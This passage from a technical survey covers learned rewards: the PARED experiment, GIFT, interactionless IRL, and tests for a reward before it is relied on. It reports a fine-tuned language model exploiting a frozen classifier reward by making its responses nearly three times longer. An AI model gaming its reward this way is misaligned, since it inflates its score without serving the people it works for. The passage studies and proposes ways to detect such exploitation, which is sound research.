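| Fine-tuned model | Refitted | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Optimising the frozen reward with all eight features made the fine-tuned model much worse. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. This happened because the classifier gave longer responses a higher score, even far beyond the length of the demonstrations. According to its weights, lengthening a response for adults from 532 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that it is a demonstration by about 11, leaving aside interactions with other features.

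Refitting kept the average length near 648 tokens, but it requires new responses from the current policy throughout training. Removing the length feature made the frozen reward almost as good as the refitted one. Knowing which features a policy could exploit can therefore help a lot when the reward has to be frozen, although these features are easier to find after the policy has exploited them.

A good classifier also isn't necessarily a good reward. For a different policy, the classifiers distinguished demonstrations from the policy's responses well, scoring 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when the classifiers picked the best of 16 responses, the judge preferred their pick to a random response only 58.2% of the time. With a policy from another model family, simply maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9%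 of comparisons, against 61.8% for PARED. Language models wrote all the demonstrations and a single model was the judge, so the results may not carry over to human experts.

Other recent methods also avoid a fixed reward. Wiliński and colleagues describe a 2025 method, RARO, that trains a policy and a critic together on pairs of expert and policy answers. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge alongside the policy, without expert reasoning, and uses the judge's probability that an answer is a reference answer as the only reward. *rePIRL* (2026) uses IRL to learn rewards for the intermediate steps of reasoning. As in adversarial imitation, a good policy from joint training doesn't show that the final reward would work on its own.

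### A reward for objects that nobody demonstrated

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, keep a robot's reward fixed and change its input instead. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush. A reward fitted to that demonstration may give arbitrary values to modelling clay, even if the person wanted to pack art supplies. GIFT works in four steps:

1. Learn a reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL.
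2. Ask a language model to compare the demonstrations with other trajectories and describe what the person wants, such as "pack art supplies".
3. For each new object, ask the language model whether it is relevant to that intent. If so, treat it as the corresponding training object, and otherwise as a distractor.
4. Apply the old reward to the translated scene.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with a pool of more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward gave the higher score to whichever of two trajectories the person would prefer. GIFT did better than the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Methods based on appearance or names confused paintbrushes with broomsticks and toothbrushes. Asking the language model to match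 objects without stating an intent also did worse. Tests of two tasks on a physical robot gave similar results.

This is evidence that background knowledge can extend an old reward to states missing from the data. But the tests only ranked given trajectories, without optimising a policy for the reward. Strong optimisation could lead a policy to objects that the language model wrongly treats as relevant. Amin and colleagues bound the error from translation under a smoothness assumption, but the bound relies on the same similarity judgements. They also note that GIFT can't yet abstain when uncertain, and that the experiments assumed accurate object descriptions.

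### The proposal to separate the reward from the policy

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper without experiments, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that rewards should not depend on any particular learner, because training reward and policy together produces rewards that are hard to inspect, correct or reuse. They propose learning a score from expert data alone, with higher values for states that resemble the expert's, and then maintaining it like software. Automated agents would search it for flaws, experts would review the most informative cases, and each correction would have to pass tests before release.

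Training the reward separately from the policy makes the reward easier to audit and removes its dependence on stale learner data, but it doesn't prevent the shift caused by optimisation. A policy trained later will still move towards states that the reward overrates, and the reward's designers will have seen no rollouts from that policy. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that, without negative examples, the score only implicitly treats states outside the expert data as bad. They propose monitoring rollouts and signs that a policy gains reward without making progress, but leave detecting shifts that the system itself causes to future work.

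How much errors in the fitted reward matter depends on how training uses it. Malomgré and Simoens suggest using it mainly as a shaping term, which doesn't change the optimal policy for the main task. An error in that term can slow learning but can't make bad behaviour optimal, though the term also can't enforce anything the main reward omits. Errors matter more in the hard penalty they propose for unsafe policies. The PARED experiment partly supports both sides, since the frozen reward failed badly but inspecting its features revealed the cause.

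### Testing a reward before relying on it

The following tests are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. They need rollouts of the optimised policy, which should come from a simulator, a learned model or a setting where mistakes are harmless.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Result that calls for new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the optimised policy | Heavy reliance on thinly covered states | Errors in well-covered states, a changed expert | Errors in thin regions could cost more than the acceptable regret |
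| Ensemble disagreement on its rollouts | Comparisons that the old data leave open | Errors that all members share | Members disagree on whether the policy beats the expert |
| A fresh policy on the frozen reward | Shortcuts, rewards that work only during joint training | Shortcuts that this optimiser didn't find | The policy outscores the expert by an implausible margin |
| True outcomes in logged data | Conflict between the reward and real results | Effects of untried actions, unrecorded causes | The plausible range includes an unacceptable return |
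| New expert judgements | Changed preferences, wrong extrapolation | Consequences the expert can't foresee | A serious objection, or too many minor ones |

#### Coverage

Coverage has to be measured for the *optimised* policy, so an old figure for the expert or an earlier learner is not enough. Suppose the optimised car spends 60% of its steps on the shoulder, but only 2% of the stored steps are there. If the error per step can be as large as 1, the shoulder alone could make the car's predicted return over 100 steps wrong by 60. An acceptable regret of 5 would then require more data from the shoulder or a tighter limit on the policy.

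*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes a related check that doesn't use the learned reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights whose absolute values sum to 1, the policy's return can fall short of the expert's by at most the largest difference in any one feature's total. For example, if the expert spends 2 steps in 100 on the shoulder and the policy spends 60, their totals for that feature differ by 58. When the largest difference is small, the policy can't do much worse than the expert under any reward of this form. A large difference doesn't necessarily mean the policy is bad, because it may come from a feature that hardly matters to the expert.

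#### Disagreement

An ensemble is a set of rewards fitted to the same problem, for example with different random starts and different samples of whole drives. Comparing their raw values state by state is misleading because rewards can differ by shaping terms without affecting any decision. A better comparison puts the rewards on a common scale, then computes the optimised policy's return minus the expert's under each one. If the policy has the higher return under three rewards and the expert has the higher return under two, the old data don't determine which is better.

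Agreement is weaker evidence, because classifiers trained on the same demonstrations as PARED might all reward length, for example. Training from different random starts may also miss some of the rewards that fit the data.

Brown and Niekum sample from the range of plausible rewards more systematically. They assume that the expert takes better actions exponentially more often, and use Bayes' rule to draw rewards in proportion to how well they explain the demonstrations. For each sampled reward $R_i$ they compute

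$$Z_i=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',R_i)-J(\hat\pi,R_i),$$

the regret of the policy if $R_i$ were true. They then sort these values and report a high one. With 1,000 independent samples, for example, the 961st smallest is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the level that regret stays below with 95% probability. If that figure is too high, they suggest asking for more demonstrations.

The bound applies to any policy and works with incomplete demonstrations, but it requires the transition probabilities, suitable features and a reasonable model of the expert's mistakes. Successive samples from the algorithm are correlated, so the stated confidence requires more than 1,000 of them.

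#### Retraining

Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward, from several random starts, shows whether the reward is useful outside the run that produced it. Policies saved during training can show whether behaviour improves at first and then gets worse as the score keeps rising.

Comparing the new policy with the expert provides a further check on the learned reward. Suppose the expert's true return is within 2 of the best possible. If the new policy beats the expert by 20 under a learned reward on the same scale, the reward must overstate the difference by at least 18. In the PARED experiment, the frozen classifiers eventually ranked the policy's responses above held-out demonstrations more than 90% of the time, a clear sign that the policy was exploiting them. The trajectories with the largest apparent advantage over the expert are good candidates for new labels.

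#### Logged outcomes

Some archives record results that matter in themselves, such as crashes, arrival times or patients' recovery. Off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how a new policy would have done, without relying on the learned reward. The simplest estimator weights each logged outcome $G_j$ by how much more often the new policy would have made the same choices. A *doubly robust* estimator combines these weights with a model $\hat q(s,a)$ of the expected outcome. For a single decision per episode it is

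$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_j)\,\hat q(s_j,a)+\frac{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi^{\text{old}}(a_j\mid s_j)}\big[G_j-\hat q(s_j,a_j)\big]\Big\}.$$

The model predicts the new policy's average outcome, and the weighted term corrects the model's mistakes on the logged choices. The estimate is right on average if the log covers every choice the new policy makes and either the old action probabilities or the outcome model is correct.

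Suppose that on each of 1,000 logged trips, the driver chose once between the lane and the shoulder. Of the 980 who chose the lane, 95% arrived safely, and of the 20 who chose the shoulder, 70% did. A policy that chooses the shoulder 60% of the time would have an estimated success rate of $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.70=80\%$, compared with 94.5% for the old drivers. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from having only 20 shoulder trips. The gap is fairly strong evidence against a reward that recommends the new policy. If the new policy's estimate were 92% with the same standard error, we couldn't tell from the log which policy was better, and the most useful new data would come from more shoulder trips.

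The estimate is biased if drivers chose the shoulder for reasons missing from the log, such as failing brakes. An episode's weight is the product of the weights for its decisions, so the effective sample size can become very small when episodes contain many decisions. Regression can avoid these products by estimating outcomes backwards from the end of the episode, but it has to extrapolate wherever the log lacks the new policy's actions.

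#### New judgements

Expert time should go to states that the optimised policy visits often and the old data cover poorly. The expert can name an action, compare two short rollouts or say whether the policy's choice is acceptable. Some questions should be about a random sample of the policy's steps in this poorly covered region, so that the answers can also be used to estimate an error rate. If the expert accepts the policy's choice in all 60 of 60 independent cases, the rate of unacceptable choices in that region is below 5% with 95% confidence. The remaining questions can target states with high estimated reward or strong disagreement. A few should cover states that are common in the old data, because the expert may have changed and may object there too.

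If any answers lead to a new reward, the tests have to be repeated, starting with coverage, because the new reward will produce a different policy. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest training that policy from the original one and pooling old and new labels, provided the expert's preferences haven't changed. If the policy still reaches poorly covered states after several rounds, restricting it to covered states is safer than continuing to refit the reward.
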